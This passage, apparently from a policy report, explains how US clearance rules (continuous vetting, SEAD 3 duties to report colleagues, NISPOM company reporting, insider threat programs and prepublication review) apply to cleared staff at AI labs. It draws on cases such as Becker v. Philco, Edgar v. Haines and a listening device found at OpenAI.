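Executive Order 12968, signed in 1995, still requires periodic reinvestigation of cleared people. In January 2017, Executive Order 13764 added a requirement for continuous evaluation and let the Director of National Intelligence set its standards. Jones explains that the older requirement could lose its effect without repeal because, in February 2020, ODNI and the Office of Personnel Management declared that anyone enrolled in a qualifying continuous vetting program counts as meeting it. The NISPOM rule sets no reinvestigation interval and directs company employees to follow their overseeing agency's guidance, so DCSA could end scheduled reinvestigations with a memo and could presumably bring them back the same way.

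Employees consent to these checks by signing releases with their questionnaire, either the SF 86 or its successor, the Personnel Vetting Questionnaire. The releases authorize investigators to obtain records from sources such as courts, employers and credit bureaus. DCSA requires new signatures five years after the date of the last questionnaire, but its guidance does not specify whether the checks stop if an employee misses this deadline. An employee can refuse to sign, but that means refusing checks that the 2017 order makes a condition of eligibility.

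Employees enrolled in continuous vetting must still report their own travel, contacts and finances. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Required Reporting for Clearance Holders* calls such reports an important part of continuous evaluation.

### Public social media

A separate rule, Security Executive Agent Directive 5 (May 2016), allows but does not require agencies to collect publicly available social media posts when they decide whether someone should get or keep a clearance. The person must first sign a release, and the information must bear on the government's criteria for eligibility. Investigators may not ask for passwords, make the person log in to a private account, or send a friend request to get around privacy settings.

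The directive also bars investigators from pursuing information about people other than the one being vetted, unless it raises a national security concern or they have a duty to report a crime. An investigator could therefore read an engineer's public posts about AI policy, but could not normally investigate the colleagues who replied.

DCSA's list of seven subjects for automated checks does not include social media. Posts seem more likely to come up during the initial investigation, or when an investigator follows up on an alert about something else.

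### AI in background checks

By June 2026, DCSA was applying AI to background checks. An official said the agency was "trying" to have AI make "little tiny decisions" and then bring the result to a human (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*).

The claim of "months to hours" cannot be true of the whole process. ClearanceJobs reported in September that a company employee's first top secret clearance took 243 days on average, and a secret clearance took 197. For top secret, the investigation took 97 days and the decision afterward took 126. If AI has reduced anything to hours, it is probably a task within the investigation.

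A DCSA service called eVetting also adjudicates less complex cases automatically, so that no one has to review them by hand. By June 2026, 39 agencies had adopted it. The Council does not describe eVetting as AI. For alerts, DCSA says that a professional reviews the case before anyone's access continues or ends. DCSA has not published a list of the smaller judgments that AI makes before a case reaches the reviewer, such as whether two records refer to the same person.

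### Delays and cost of the computer system

Continuous vetting is supposed to run on the National Background Investigation Services (NBIS), a system the Defense Department has been building since 2016. The project followed two cyberattacks on the Office of Personnel Management in 2015, which exposed vetting files and other sensitive data on more than 22 million people. The department expected to finish in 2019, but it missed several deadlines and paused the work in early 2024. It now plans to modernize the old systems, which continuous vetting still runs on, instead of building entirely new ones.

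Czyz testified that the cost was $2.4 billion through fiscal year 2024, including upkeep of the old systems, with another $2.2 billion projected through 2031. GAO judged the new cost estimate reliable but not the schedule. DCSA had not identified which tasks would delay the whole project if they ran late, and had not done a risk analysis. Program officials replied that such methods did not suit how they developed software.

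The target for completing NBIS is now the end of fiscal year 2027, and the target for the wider reform has moved from 2026 to 2028. A third of the agencies GAO surveyed said the delays had disrupted continuous vetting. The Council itself rated progress on risk management, the goal that includes continuous vetting, as "Poor" in its report for April through June 2026.

### What the employer sees

The lab's FSO can look up in DISS whether an employee is enrolled and when the employee last submitted a questionnaire, but has a much less complete view of alerts. The FSO may first hear of an alert when the employee mentions it, when DCSA needs help finding someone, or when a transfer to another program stalls.

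A new government portal could leave the FSO with even less information. The Individual Engagement Platform, launched in early 2026, lets people follow their own cases, and the Council planned to add self-reporting by September. At the March meeting, a participant, Douglas Cameron, asked how companies could report adverse information to the government if employees sent it to DCSA without telling the FSO. DCSA had not answered when ISOO published the minutes in June.

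Companies have also been waiting for a policy on what the government should share with them about possible insider threats among their cleared staff. According to the minutes, the policy had been in development for more than three years, and in March 2026 the Director of National Intelligence was close to signing it. The present arrangement gives employees some privacy, since the government may not tell their employer about a debt or an arrest. A lab that wants to know about these has to ask its staff or run its own checks.

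### What the checks reveal about the employer

All seven subjects concern the individual. When ClearanceJobs (2024) reported on Rap Back, the service had produced 2,232 alerts that year among some 602,000 enrolled people. Of these alerts, 1,258 were for arrests. The others included warrants and court updates, and one concerned a dead person whose fingerprints police had found at a crime scene. The government would learn nothing about a lab's models, safety tests or commercial plans from alerts like these.

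The checks could still reveal some information about the employer indirectly. Since DISS links each enrolled person to a security office, DCSA can presumably count a lab's cleared staff. Large deposits to several colleagues in the same week might point to a company share sale, and a cluster of trips to one city to a negotiation. A lawsuit between an employee and the lab could appear in public records. But DCSA describes staff reviewing alerts about one person at a time. To learn much about a lab, someone would have to group the alerts by employer and look for patterns, which none of DCSA's published descriptions mention.

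The five-year questionnaire probably reveals more because it covers jobs, supervisors and foreign contacts, but even that mostly outlines a person's career. If an engineer ran a safety test that failed and her lab hid the result from the Defense Department, the automated checks would almost certainly not detect it, though they would probably flag her if she stopped paying her mortgage.

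## Reporting colleagues, and what the company passes on

Automated checks can find an arrest or an unpaid debt, but they won't show that an engineer has started drinking at lunch or leaves classified papers on the desk. The government relies on coworkers to notice such things. SEAD 3 requires cleared employees to report certain behavior by other cleared people. The NISPOM rule requires their company to pass much of this on to the government, along with other information about its staff and premises.

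### Eight kinds of behavior

Paragraph F.3 of SEAD 3 applies at every clearance level. In it, ODNI lists eight things that covered individuals must report about other covered individuals if they may be of security or counterintelligence concern:

1. Unwillingness to follow rules and regulations or to cooperate with security requirements
2. Unexplained affluence or excessive debt
3. Alcohol abuse
4. Illegal use or misuse of drugs
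5. Apparent or suspected mental health issues, if there is reason to believe they may affect the person's ability to protect classified or other legally protected information
6. Criminal conduct
7. Any activity that raises doubts about whether the person's continued eligibility is "clearly consistent with the interests of national security"
8. Misuse of government property or information systems

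Several of these items call for judgment. The directive does not define alcohol abuse or excessive debt, or explain how much an employee must know about a colleague's income before a new car counts as unexplained affluence. Only the mental health item requires a reason to think the problem affects the person's ability to protect information. The seventh item is a catch-all that repeats the government's test for holding a clearance, so an employee who takes it literally has to guess what an adjudicator would think.

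The directive contains little guidance on writing such a report. Appendix A, which lists what other reports must contain, has no entry for a colleague's drinking or unexplained wealth, and paragraph F.3 sets no deadline.

An employee who stays silent risks their own clearance, because the directive lets agencies revoke eligibility for failure to report. The Department of Defense's *Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive 3* (2020) says the department may act against the eligibility of its own staff if they are proven to have failed to report facts about a coworker. The U.S. Army's *Army Implementation of Security Executive Agent Directive (SEAD) 3* adds that reporting "is not discretionary". The Defense Department memo does not bind company employees unless their contract applies it, but the directive's general penalty still covers them.

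### Only other cleared people

The duty under F.3 concerns only "other covered individuals", so it does not require a cleared researcher to report an uncleared colleague, whatever that colleague does. At a lab where only some staff work on classified contracts, most of the people a cleared researcher meets in a day may fall outside the duty.

The other person does not have to work for the same employer, however, because the directive's definition includes government employees, contractors, subcontractors and consultants. An OpenAI engineer who helps a military unit use a model might have to report a cleared official in that unit or a cleared technician from the cloud provider.

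Employees may also not know which colleagues are cleared. The records are in government systems that security staff use and other employees cannot search. An employee who is unsure can ask the FSO, though the FSO may infer from the question alone that something is wrong.

### What the company must report

A report about a colleague normally goes to the FSO first. Another part of the NISPOM rule, 32 CFR 117.8 (*Reporting requirements*), determines what the company must then send to the government.

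The broadest category is adverse information. The definition that Exum and McEllen quote from the rule includes anything that "adversely reflects on the integrity or character of a cleared employee". It also includes signs that the person may be less able to protect classified information, should clearly not have access to it, or is an insider threat. The company must report such information about any employee with eligibility, however it learned of it. If a lab's human resources department finds that a cleared engineer faked expense claims, the lab probably has to report that to DCSA.

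Firing the engineer does not remove the duty to report. If the engineer works at a government site, the company must also send a copy of the report, and later its outcome, to the security office there.

The company must also report suspicious contacts, including attempts by anyone, of any nationality, to get unauthorized access to classified information or to "elicit information" from an employee with eligibility. The phrase "elicit information" is not limited to classified information. SEAD 3 might not require a researcher to report a stranger who asks about an unclassified training method, but if the researcher tells the FSO, the company may have to report the contact.

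When someone reports a security violation involving classified information, the company must immediately start a preliminary inquiry, which includes checking whether the information was classified. If the inquiry confirms a loss, a compromise or a suspected compromise, the company promptly sends an initial report. A final report at the end of the investigation gives the full name and Social Security number of whoever was mainly responsible, any earlier incidents that person was responsible for, and the disciplinary action taken.

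In the final report, the company must also state whether the employee deliberately disregarded the rules, was negligent, or showed a pattern of carelessness or poor judgment. If a cleared engineer pasted a classified paragraph into an ordinary commercial chatbot, the government would receive the engineer's name and the employer's opinion on whether it was a mistake. The company must have a graduated scale of penalties for violations and track violations over time to spot people who repeatedly make small errors.

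Other reports cover more routine events, such as an employee's death, change of name, change of citizenship or departure. The company must make a less routine report, including the reason, when an employee no longer wants access to classified information or wants to stop an application for a clearance.

The company must also report changes in its own ownership or control, and talks that may reasonably be expected to lead to effective control by a foreign interest. A cleared defense contractor must immediately report cyber incidents on systems approved for classified work. It must also give Defense Department staff, on request, the access they need to determine whether an intruder took the department's information.

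The table compares the main reports about people.

| Report | Whose conduct it can concern | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's report under SEAD 3, F.3 | Other covered individuals, at any employer | The company's FSO |
| Adverse information | The company's own employees with eligibility | The agency overseeing the company |
| Suspicious contact | Anyone who approaches an employee with eligibility or seeks unauthorized access to the cleared facility | The agency overseeing the company |
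| Loss or compromise of classified information | Whoever was responsible | The agency overseeing the company |
| Possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or subversive activities | Anyone, at any of the company's locations | The FBI, with a copy to the overseeing agency |

### Reports to the FBI

A cleared company must report to the FBI information that comes to its attention about possible espionage, sabotage, terrorism or "subversive activities" at "any of its locations". The text does not require that the suspect hold a clearance, that the site be cleared, or that classified information be at risk. A cleared lab could therefore have to report an uncleared employee in an office where nobody does classified work, even though that employee's cleared colleagues have no duty under F.3 to tell anyone.

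The company may phone the FBI first, but it must follow up in writing whatever the FBI decides to do about the call.

It is unclear how far this duty extends. First, the section does not define espionage. Stealing a lab's trade secrets for a foreign government seems to qualify, at least as possible espionage, while stealing them for a rival American company probably does not. Second, the duty falls on the contractor. If a lab has put its classified work in a subsidiary, "its locations" might mean only the subsidiary's offices, not the parent's research buildings.

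This duty covers events like one at OpenAI in the fall of 2026. According to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder on or about September 30 in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Someone had wrapped it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port on the back of a television. OpenAI determined that the device had been there since about September 28 and its contents were encrypted. Meetings in the room often dealt with confidential research, product plans and the company's dealings with governments.

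On October 9, federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi national who had been an engineer at OpenAI since July 2025. Security footage showed him on several dates near a conference room where a listening device was found, although he had no authority to use the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026), an Associated Press story, reported that the company then put a camera in the room, which recorded him checking behind the television. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, but not with espionage. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted the recordings for.

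Later details made a foreign connection look more plausible. The Reuters report *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (AsiaOne, 2026) described frequent contact between Alfozan and a member of the Saudi royal family, who had tried to hire him for an AI start-up in Saudi Arabia. According to a court filing, Alfozan had used an internal AI tool to look up which OpenAI officials were likely to meet Saudi ministers. His lawyers did not respond to Reuters.

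Nothing in these accounts suggests that Alfozan held a clearance, and as a foreign national he could have had at most a limited authorization. If he had neither, a cleared colleague who saw him near the room had no duty under F.3 to report him. But a hidden recorder in an executive meeting room could be espionage. If OpenAI held a facility clearance at the time, the NISPOM rule would have required the company to send a written report to the FBI and a copy to its overseeing agency, even if no one ever discussed classified work in that room.

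OpenAI did go to the FBI. It didn't cite a legal duty as the reason in its statement, and a company that finds a listening device in its boardroom has good reasons to call the authorities even without one. The rule would mainly have removed the option of handling the matter quietly.

### Insider threat programs

The NISPOM rule also requires every cleared company to run an insider threat program, which brings together information from separate offices. A security team may know that an engineer has broken a storage rule twice, while his manager knows that he is angry about a missed promotion and the IT department knows that he downloads files at night. Each fact may mean little alone, so the program's senior official is supposed to review them together and decide whether the company must report them.

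Under the model procedure in *Standard Practice and Procedures*, which the industry security group FISWG wrote for cleared companies, employees receive insider threat training before they first get access to classified information. They also take a refresher at least once a year that concentrates on reporting. According to Exum and McEllen, DCSA requires each company to have a written plan that includes a process for covered individuals to alert the company to the behavior of others. DCSA began checking companies' compliance with SEAD 3 in its security reviews on March 1, 2022.

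The required reports cover threats to classified information and to people with access to it, but not every insider risk an AI developer worries about. For example, an uncleared researcher who plans to take model weights to a competitor may be the lab's most serious insider risk without threatening any classified information.

Labs deal with that risk through their own security programs, which can cover all staff and follow rules the company sets. AsiaOne reported that OpenAI moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure in August 2026, after years of internal complaints. Some complaints were that anyone with access to the company's code could see details of many unrelated projects.

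The two kinds of program are likely to overlap. The same investigators may work on both, and a download alert from the lab's own monitoring becomes adverse information if it casts doubt on a cleared employee. Monitoring meant to protect trade secrets may therefore also lead to reports to the government about cleared staff.

### Protections for the people involved

The NISPOM rule forbids companies to make reports "based on rumor or innuendo" but does not specify how much evidence they need. The FISWG procedure calls for the FSO to investigate each report of adverse information and to send only what the FSO has verified. The Defense Department's memo for its own staff is more precise about hearsay. Hearsay is not enough by itself under the memo, which describes it as an account of what someone else may have heard or seen, with no independent facts to back it up.

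Verification depends heavily on the judgment of one company employee, the FSO. An FSO who sets a high standard may hold back true reports, but a low standard may damage someone's career over a misunderstanding. The Defense Department tries to limit this discretion among its own staff. Its memo bars supervisors and security managers from "mitigating" derogatory information or screening out reports because of who made them. The corresponding section of the NISPOM rule has no such ban, and it doesn't require the company to tell the reported employee about the report or hear their side before passing it on.

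Someone who reports a colleague has limited protection too. A company must clearly mark a report that contains information given in confidence. If the colleague later requests the file under the Privacy Act, the government can withhold details that would identify the source, provided it expressly promised the source confidentiality. An employee who tells the FSO about a teammate without asking for that promise may not have this protection. Even with it, the teammate may work out who made the report, especially in a research team of five.

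#### Defamation suits

The company has much stronger protection. The NISPOM rule provides that a contractor may not be liable for defaming an employee in a report that its contract or the rule required. The provision is based on a case from the 1960s.

In *Becker v. Philco Corp* (1964), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia recounts that a deputy security officer at the electronics company Philco phoned her security director in June 1962 about a suspected compromise of classified information. Her report concerned two employees, Leo Becker and James Taglia. The director had her put it in writing and investigated. Philco then reported to the Defense Department. The two men lost their clearances and, as a result, their jobs. They sued, alleging that the company's statements were false and malicious.

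The trial court dismissed the case, and the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit affirmed the dismissal in *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967). The courts treated the report as absolutely privileged, so the privilege applied even if the statements were false and the company acted from malice. The employees therefore never got a trial on whether Philco had lied.

The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, *Becker v. Philco Corporation* (1967), over a dissent. In the passage on FindLaw, the dissent objected that the Secretary of Defense had never tried to give contractors this immunity, and called the lower court's decision to grant it an "unwarranted step".

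The argument for the privilege is that companies would hesitate to report real problems if each report could lead to a lawsuit. But the privilege protects a manager who wants to get rid of someone as well as it protects an honest security officer. A qualified privilege, which a plaintiff can defeat by proving malice, would have protected the officer but not the manager.

Later cases had the same outcome. Virginia Defamation Lawyer's *No Defamation Liability for Statements made to FBI During Background Check* describes a former employee's suit against the contractor MITRE and three of its supervisors. They had allegedly told the FBI that he was untruthful and had lied about his wife having cancer. As the title indicates, they were not liable for defamation.

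These decisions come from courts in and around Virginia and do not bind courts in California, where most large AI developers are. But the NISPOM rule applies nationwide, and a lab would certainly rely on its text. The protection is tied to reports that the rule or a contract requires, so it would be weaker if a lab volunteered something it had no duty to report, or repeated the accusation to a journalist or another employer.

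#### Knowingly false reports

In *Rattigan v. Holder*, the federal appeals court in Washington left employees a limited way to sue over false security reports about them. Wilfred Rattigan, an FBI official posted to Saudi Arabia, argued that colleagues had raised security concerns about him in retaliation for his discrimination complaints. The government wanted the whole case dismissed because courts generally refuse to review clearance decisions.

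In 2012 the appeals court distinguished reporting someone from deciding to investigate them or revoke their clearance. It held that an employee can sue over a report under federal employment discrimination law, but must show that the person who made it had a discriminatory or retaliatory motive and knew the information was false. An exaggerated or careless report is not enough, because the court wanted to avoid discouraging employees from reporting honest doubts. Rattigan lost in 2015 because he could not show that the report's author had knowingly included false information.

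This gives an employee of an AI lab little to rely on. Rattigan worked for the government, and it is less clear how the standard would apply to a private employer. It would not help someone whose manager lied out of personal dislike or over an AI safety dispute, unless the employee could connect the lie to discrimination or illegal retaliation. Lying to a federal agency can also be a crime, but only prosecutors can bring that case.

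### Whether coworkers actually report

Most of the research on this question comes from the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), which belonged to the Department of Defense. For *Improving Supervisor and Coworker Reporting of Information of Security Concern*, Wood and Marshall-Mies (2003) interviewed 45 security staff and other managers at 20 federal agencies, half of them outside the department, and held focus groups with supervisors and employees. They concluded that coworkers very rarely report one another.

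None of the agencies kept data on how often people used their reporting channels, so the numbers in the study come from earlier research:

- In a 1991 study, security managers rated how willing different groups were to share information with them, on a scale from 1 to 10. Coworkers averaged 3.2 and supervisors 5.8.
- A review of 864 cases in which the government revoked a clearance in fiscal year 1998 found that coworkers had supplied about 1 percent of the damaging information, or less. In the cases of contractor employees, 19 percent came from the employees themselves and 5 percent from supervisors.
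- A review of 4,721 periodic reinvestigations at four agencies found that coworkers gave investigators relevant information in 1 to 3 percent of the cases where investigators interviewed them. Ex-spouses did so in 16 to 29 percent, though investigators interviewed few of them.

The last two figures do not prove that coworkers kept quiet, because many may have had nothing to report. Another agency, the Merit Systems Protection Board, surveyed 13,432 federal employees and asked what they had seen, so its results are more useful here. Of those who had seen someone use an official position for personal benefit, 35 percent reported it. The rate was 78 percent among those who had seen someone take a bribe or kickback, but that group had only 23 people.

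Focus group participants likewise said they would report a clear threat to national security, but hesitated over "the personal things", as one supervisor put it. They did not see how a colleague's drinking or debts led to espionage. They also feared that reporting would harm the colleague or themselves, and their training rarely explained which behavior they had to report. A literature review for the study found that people are less likely to report someone they depend on, which may matter at a lab where a researcher's next paper or promotion depends on a few close collaborators.

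Two spy cases in the study show why it matters whether coworkers report what they see. Jonathan Pollard, a Navy intelligence analyst who spied for Israel, came under investigation after a coworker saw him leave the building with top secret material on a Friday afternoon. Jerry Whitworth's Navy colleagues saw him copy a sensitive communications line and knew that he took classified papers home. They assumed he was catching up on work and said nothing, and his spy ring continued.

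Wood and Marshall-Mies recommended that everyone be required to report a short list of serious behaviors, while supervisors would handle personal problems through treatment and counseling. They also wanted to guarantee confidentiality to anyone who asked for it. PERSEREC produced such a list, which ODNI's *Personnel Security* describes as covering behaviors that need "little or no speculation". But when ODNI wrote SEAD 3, it kept alcohol, debt, mental health and the catch-all, the kinds of report employees had been least willing to make.

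A later PERSEREC study, *Personnel Security Underreporting* (Dickerhoof, Zimmerman and colleagues, 2019), tried to measure the gap directly. It took records of serious events, including sexual assault reports, positive drug tests and arrests, from five Defense Department data sources and checked whether a matching security report existed in the department's clearance system at the time. Between 65 and 99 percent of events had no matching report, depending on the kind of event and how strict the matching was.

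The high end of that range comes from narrow matching, such as counting only reports filed within a month under one category. Even with the loosest matching, over six months, 81 percent of sexual assaults, 86 percent of arrests and 91 percent of positive drug tests had no report. The drug test result is the most striking, because the laboratory sends each positive result straight to the service member's commander, so someone in authority knew and did not file.

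This study measured what commanders and security managers entered in the system, so it cannot show how often coworkers reported a colleague. It also covered mostly military personnel. Only 7,381 of the roughly 200,000 people in the combined sample were contractors, and company FSOs may behave differently because DCSA inspects their work. The study could not establish whether the missing reports had harmed national security.

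There seems to be no newer measurement. PERSEREC published another report in 2019 on why supervisors fail to report, based on a literature review and interviews with experts. PERSEREC closed on October 1, 2024, according to the Office of People Analytics' *Personnel Security*.

Continuous vetting has since reduced the need for coworkers to report arrests and bankruptcies. Coworkers remain the main source of reports about heavy drinking, odd behavior and disregard for security rules, but the older research suggests that they are reluctant to report these.

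### Three colleagues at one lab

Suppose a safety researcher has secret eligibility and works at a lab with a facility clearance. Over one month she becomes concerned about three colleagues.

The first is a cleared engineer who often smells of alcohol at morning meetings and has twice been too drunk to work. She has to report him, because alcohol abuse is on the F.3 list and the directive does not require any sign that he has mishandled classified information. One drunken evening at a company party would probably not require a report. She tells the FSO what she saw and when, and leaves out office gossip about his divorce. The FSO checks with the engineer's manager, who confirms both incidents, and then reports the engineer to DCSA.

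She could also urge him to get help. If he enters treatment, he has to report it himself, but she still has to report what she has already seen. The research suggests that many people in her position would talk to him and not tell the FSO.

The second colleague, a cleared engineer, signs an open letter against the lab's contract with the military and criticizes the contract at a staff meeting. On a sensible reading she has nothing to report, because objecting to a contract is not on the list and is different from refusing to follow security rules. But the catch-all is vague enough that a coworker who considers him disloyal could cite it, and the FSO would then have to decide whether the letter casts doubt on his eligibility. If the FSO reported him, he would have little chance of winning a defamation suit.

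But she must report him if he tells her that he will stop locking up classified documents or plans to send some to a reporter. Using an approved channel to complain about illegal conduct is different, because whistleblower laws may protect the complaint.

The government could also learn of his protest without anyone accusing him of anything. If he asks to give up his access because he no longer wants to do military work, the lab must report the request and his reason. A federal agency would then have a record of his objection to the contract, even though he had only asked to leave the classified project.

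The third colleague has no clearance. She sees him copying thousands of internal files on model training to a personal account. This may be the most serious of the three cases, but SEAD 3 does not require her to report him under F.3. The lab has no adverse information to report either, since he has no eligibility. Her employment contract or the lab's security policy may well require her to report him, but she would owe that duty to the company.

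If she tells the FSO, the lab has to consider what the copying might mean. If any of the files are classified, it must start an inquiry into a possible compromise. If there are signs that he is working for a foreign government, it must write to the FBI, even if all the files are unclassified and his office is far from any classified work. If he only wants the files for his own start-up, the lab can call the police, sue him or fire him, but the NISPOM rule probably does not require it to tell the government.

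These situations can be hard to tell apart at first. The Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that a jury convicted Linwei Ding of stealing thousands of pages of Google's AI trade secrets for the benefit of China, on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. A coworker who saw someone copying files like these would be unlikely to know whom they were for. The duty to report to the FBI covers "possible" espionage, so a cleared lab need not be certain before it reports, but it can act only if someone tells it what they saw.

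## Prepublication review and lifelong secrecy agreements

Anyone who gets access to classified information promises never to disclose it to unauthorized people. Many also promise to submit certain texts for prepublication review, so that officials can remove classified information before anyone without clearance sees the text. Both promises last for life.

A person's promises depend on the forms he or she signed, and people at the same lab may have signed different ones. An engineer with secret access may have signed only the standard form, while a colleague who came from the CIA has probably signed three.

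### What each agreement requires

The standard nondisclosure agreement is the SF 312, which the government reprints in its *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement (Standard Form 312) Briefing Booklet*. The signer agrees never to disclose classified information without either officially verifying that the recipient may have it or getting written notice that the government permits the disclosure. A signer who is unsure whether something is classified must check with an authorized official before disclosing it. The signer also assigns to the government any royalties or other payments earned by disclosing classified information in breach of the agreement.

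The SF 312 does not require signers to submit manuscripts for review. A Justice Department rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) makes review mandatory only where a nondisclosure agreement expressly provides for it. The rule encourages everyone else to submit material if they think it may contain classified information.

The Department of Defense asks for more. The Fourth Circuit appeals court summarized the department's policy in *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), the main recent case on prepublication review. Current and former employees, contractors and service members must submit official department information for review before releasing it if it concerns military matters, national security or "subjects of significant concern" to the department. An engineer who helped a military unit use a lab's model would therefore have to submit an article about that work, even if she had signed only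 the SF 312.

The consequences of ignoring the department's policy are less clear. Anuradha Bhagwati, a plaintiff in *Edgar* and a former Marine officer who had held a secret clearance, published a memoir about misogyny, racism and sexual violence in the military without submitting it for review. She told the court she still worried that the department might punish her.

Form 4414, the separate agreement for SCI, does require signers to submit their writing for review. They must submit "any writing or other preparation in any form, including a work of fiction" to the agency that granted their SCI access if it contains or purports to contain SCI, if it describes activities that produce or relate to SCI, or if they have reason to believe that it derives from SCI. Because of the word "purports", a signer who invents a secret and presents it as real must submit that too.

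The government has used a separate form for SCI since at least the 1980s, when GAO described the arrangement in testimony. An official who left long ago may have signed an earlier version, such as DD Form 1847-1, whose terms are similar.

Intelligence agencies add their own agreements. CIA officers sign a secrecy agreement when they join, which ClearanceJobs identifies as Form 368. According to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board* page, they must submit anything related to intelligence that they plan to share. This includes writing on any topic on which they had access to classified information at the agency, even if the topic was not part of their daily work. Scientific and technological developments count when the author discusses them "in an intelligence context". A former CIA analyst at a lab would have to submit an essay on how spy agencies might use language models,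 but not one on how to train models more cheaply, unless she had seen classified material on that subject.

The NSA's rules apply to its "affiliates", a term that includes contractors, subcontractors, consultants and grantees as well as employees (NSA, 2021). An engineer at an AI lab who works on an NSA contract therefore has the same lifelong duty as a career NSA officer, even if she has never been a government employee.

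| Agreement | Who signs it | What the signer must submit | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| SF 312 | Everyone with access to classified information | Nothing under the form itself, but the signer must check anything doubtful | For life |
| Form 4414 | Everyone with access to SCI | Writing that contains, describes or may derive from SCI | For life |
| CIA secrecy agreement | CIA officers; contractors sign a version that fits their contract | Anything related to intelligence, or to topics on which the signer had classified access | For life |
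| NSA nondisclosure agreement | NSA employees, contractors and other affiliates | Anything that uses information gained through the NSA | For life |

Companies face a separate restriction under the NISPOM rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, which bars contractors from releasing information about a classified contract to the public without prior review and clearance, even if the information is unclassified. The security specification attached to each contract names the office that must approve the release. A lab needs this approval to publish a case study about a classified deployment, whatever agreements the employee who drafts it has signed. Because the restriction applies to contractors, it does not seem to bind an engineer who has left the lab, though her own agreements still do.

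### How the NSA reviews a manuscript

Suppose a former NSA employee has written an article about her time there. She no longer has access to the agency's classified network, so she prints the article and mails it to the review office at Fort Meade, Maryland. According to the NSA's *Prepublication Review* page, the package must include the title, the author's contact details, the intended audience or publication and any deadline. If the article names current or former affiliates, she usually needs their written consent.

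The office accepts only the full and final text. It sends her a receipt, consults experts inside the agency, and may pass the article to other agencies whose information it might contain. The reviewers check whether the article contains classified information or material that another law protects, and whether it is consistent with NSA, Defense Department and intelligence community policy. The CIA's standard is narrower on paper, since its regulation, as the Fourth Circuit quotes it, limits review to whether a text contains classified information.

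An author cannot defend a passage just by citing a newspaper that printed the same fact. Under the 2021 policy, affiliates may freely reuse only what authorized government sources have released. Reviewers may approve a fact that is independently public if the author cites official unclassified sources and publication would not confirm a secret or do further damage. In judging the damage, they may consider how much authority the author's NSA experience would lend to the claim, so a former affiliate may have to cut a sentence that someone without that experience could publish.

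The policy also bars authors from using information that could describe an invention unless someone has filed a patent application for it or NSA lawyers have confirmed that the agency will not file one.

The NSA's policy gives reviewers 25 working days. The agency's web page lists 30 business days, perhaps because the agency has revised the policy since 2021. Even if the deadline passes without an answer, the author may not publish until she receives written permission.

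Approval covers only the text that reviewers saw. The author can fix grammar or delete passages without asking again, but any new information or context requires another review. This fits badly with scientific publishing, because an author whose referee asks for another experiment may need a second approval before resubmitting the paper.

If the reviewers require cuts, she has 20 business days to appeal in writing to the head of the NSA's information management office. She must identify the disputed passages and explain why she objects. A decision is due within 30 business days and is final within the agency. Even if the NSA meets its deadlines, an author who takes the full 20 days to appeal could wait 75 business days, or about 15 weeks, from submission to final decision.

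After that she can sue. The FBI's *Prepublication Review* states that authors on the Justice Department's staff must keep withholding whatever the government considers classified until any civil case is over. The NSA also keeps copies of submitted manuscripts, which a privacy notice lists among its records (NSA, 2010).

Other agencies run similar systems with different time frames. The CIA generally aims to finish reviews within 30 days but may take more time for long or complex texts. ODNI aims for 30 calendar days "as priorities and resources allow". The Defense Department advises authors to submit articles at least 10 working days before publication and books at least 30. All of these agencies allow internal appeals.

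### Volume, delays and disputed cuts

The Knight First Amendment Institute, one of the two groups that brought *Edgar v. Haines*, says on its page about the case that millions of people are subject to prepublication review. That includes military personnel, most of whom will never write anything that needs review. Neither the CIA nor the NSA gives a count of submissions on its public review page.

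The CIA's page suggests a heavy workload. The agency asks people to submit no more than two résumés, cover letters, LinkedIn updates or similar items a year to keep waiting times down, and it warns that reviewing even a résumé may take weeks or months. This could slow down an officer applying to AI labs. The résumé cannot name specific countries or give exact staff numbers or budgets. Once the board has approved it, applicants can tailor it to each job as long as they add nothing new about the agency.

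The current list of items for review includes speeches, screenplays and tattoos. In an older account of its review board, the CIA mentioned a cookbook of recipes that officers and their spouses had collected abroad, and a spy video game by former CIA director William Colby and a KGB general.

The best figures on delay come from the *Edgar* plaintiffs, all former government employees:

- Timothy Edgar, who had worked at ODNI, submitted a book on surveillance in October 2016. ODNI sent it on to the CIA and the NSA, and the review took until January 2017. He accepted cuts he disagreed with so as not to delay publication.
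- Richard Immerman, also formerly of ODNI, waited from January to July 2013 for the review of his history of the CIA. He appealed, and in the end published about 80 percent of the text that the agencies had first told him to remove.
- Melvin Goodman submitted nine books to the CIA. Reviews typically took less than two months, but the latest took eleven.
- Mark Fallon, who had worked for the Defense Department, submitted a book in January 2017 and got it back in August. Some of the cuts concerned material that had already appeared in unclassified congressional reports.

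These are the plaintiffs' accounts, and no court tested them because the judge dismissed the case before trial. The plaintiffs also had reason to sue, so their experience is probably worse than average. On its *Pre-Publication Review* page, the U.S. Naval Cryptologic Veterans Association, which was not a plaintiff, tells contributors to its magazine that NSA review can take "30 to 90 days or more", which is still well past the agency's target for many articles.

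Immerman's result is the most informative of the four because the agencies themselves conceded. If four-fifths of the original cuts were unnecessary, an author who does not appeal may lose a lot of text that was never secret. Similarly, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry *The CIA and the Cult of Intelligence*, the government first demanded 339 deletions from the book by Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, and reduced them to 168 after negotiating with his lawyers.

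### United States v. Marchetti

Marchetti's dispute with the CIA also produced the first major ruling on prepublication review. He had worked at the agency for almost 14 years, including as an executive assistant to its deputy director. After resigning in 1969, he wrote a spy novel and a critical magazine article. In March 1972 he sent *Esquire* and six other publishers an article about his experiences, which the government said contained classified information. The government went to court in April and won an order requiring him to submit his writing about intelligence to the CIA.

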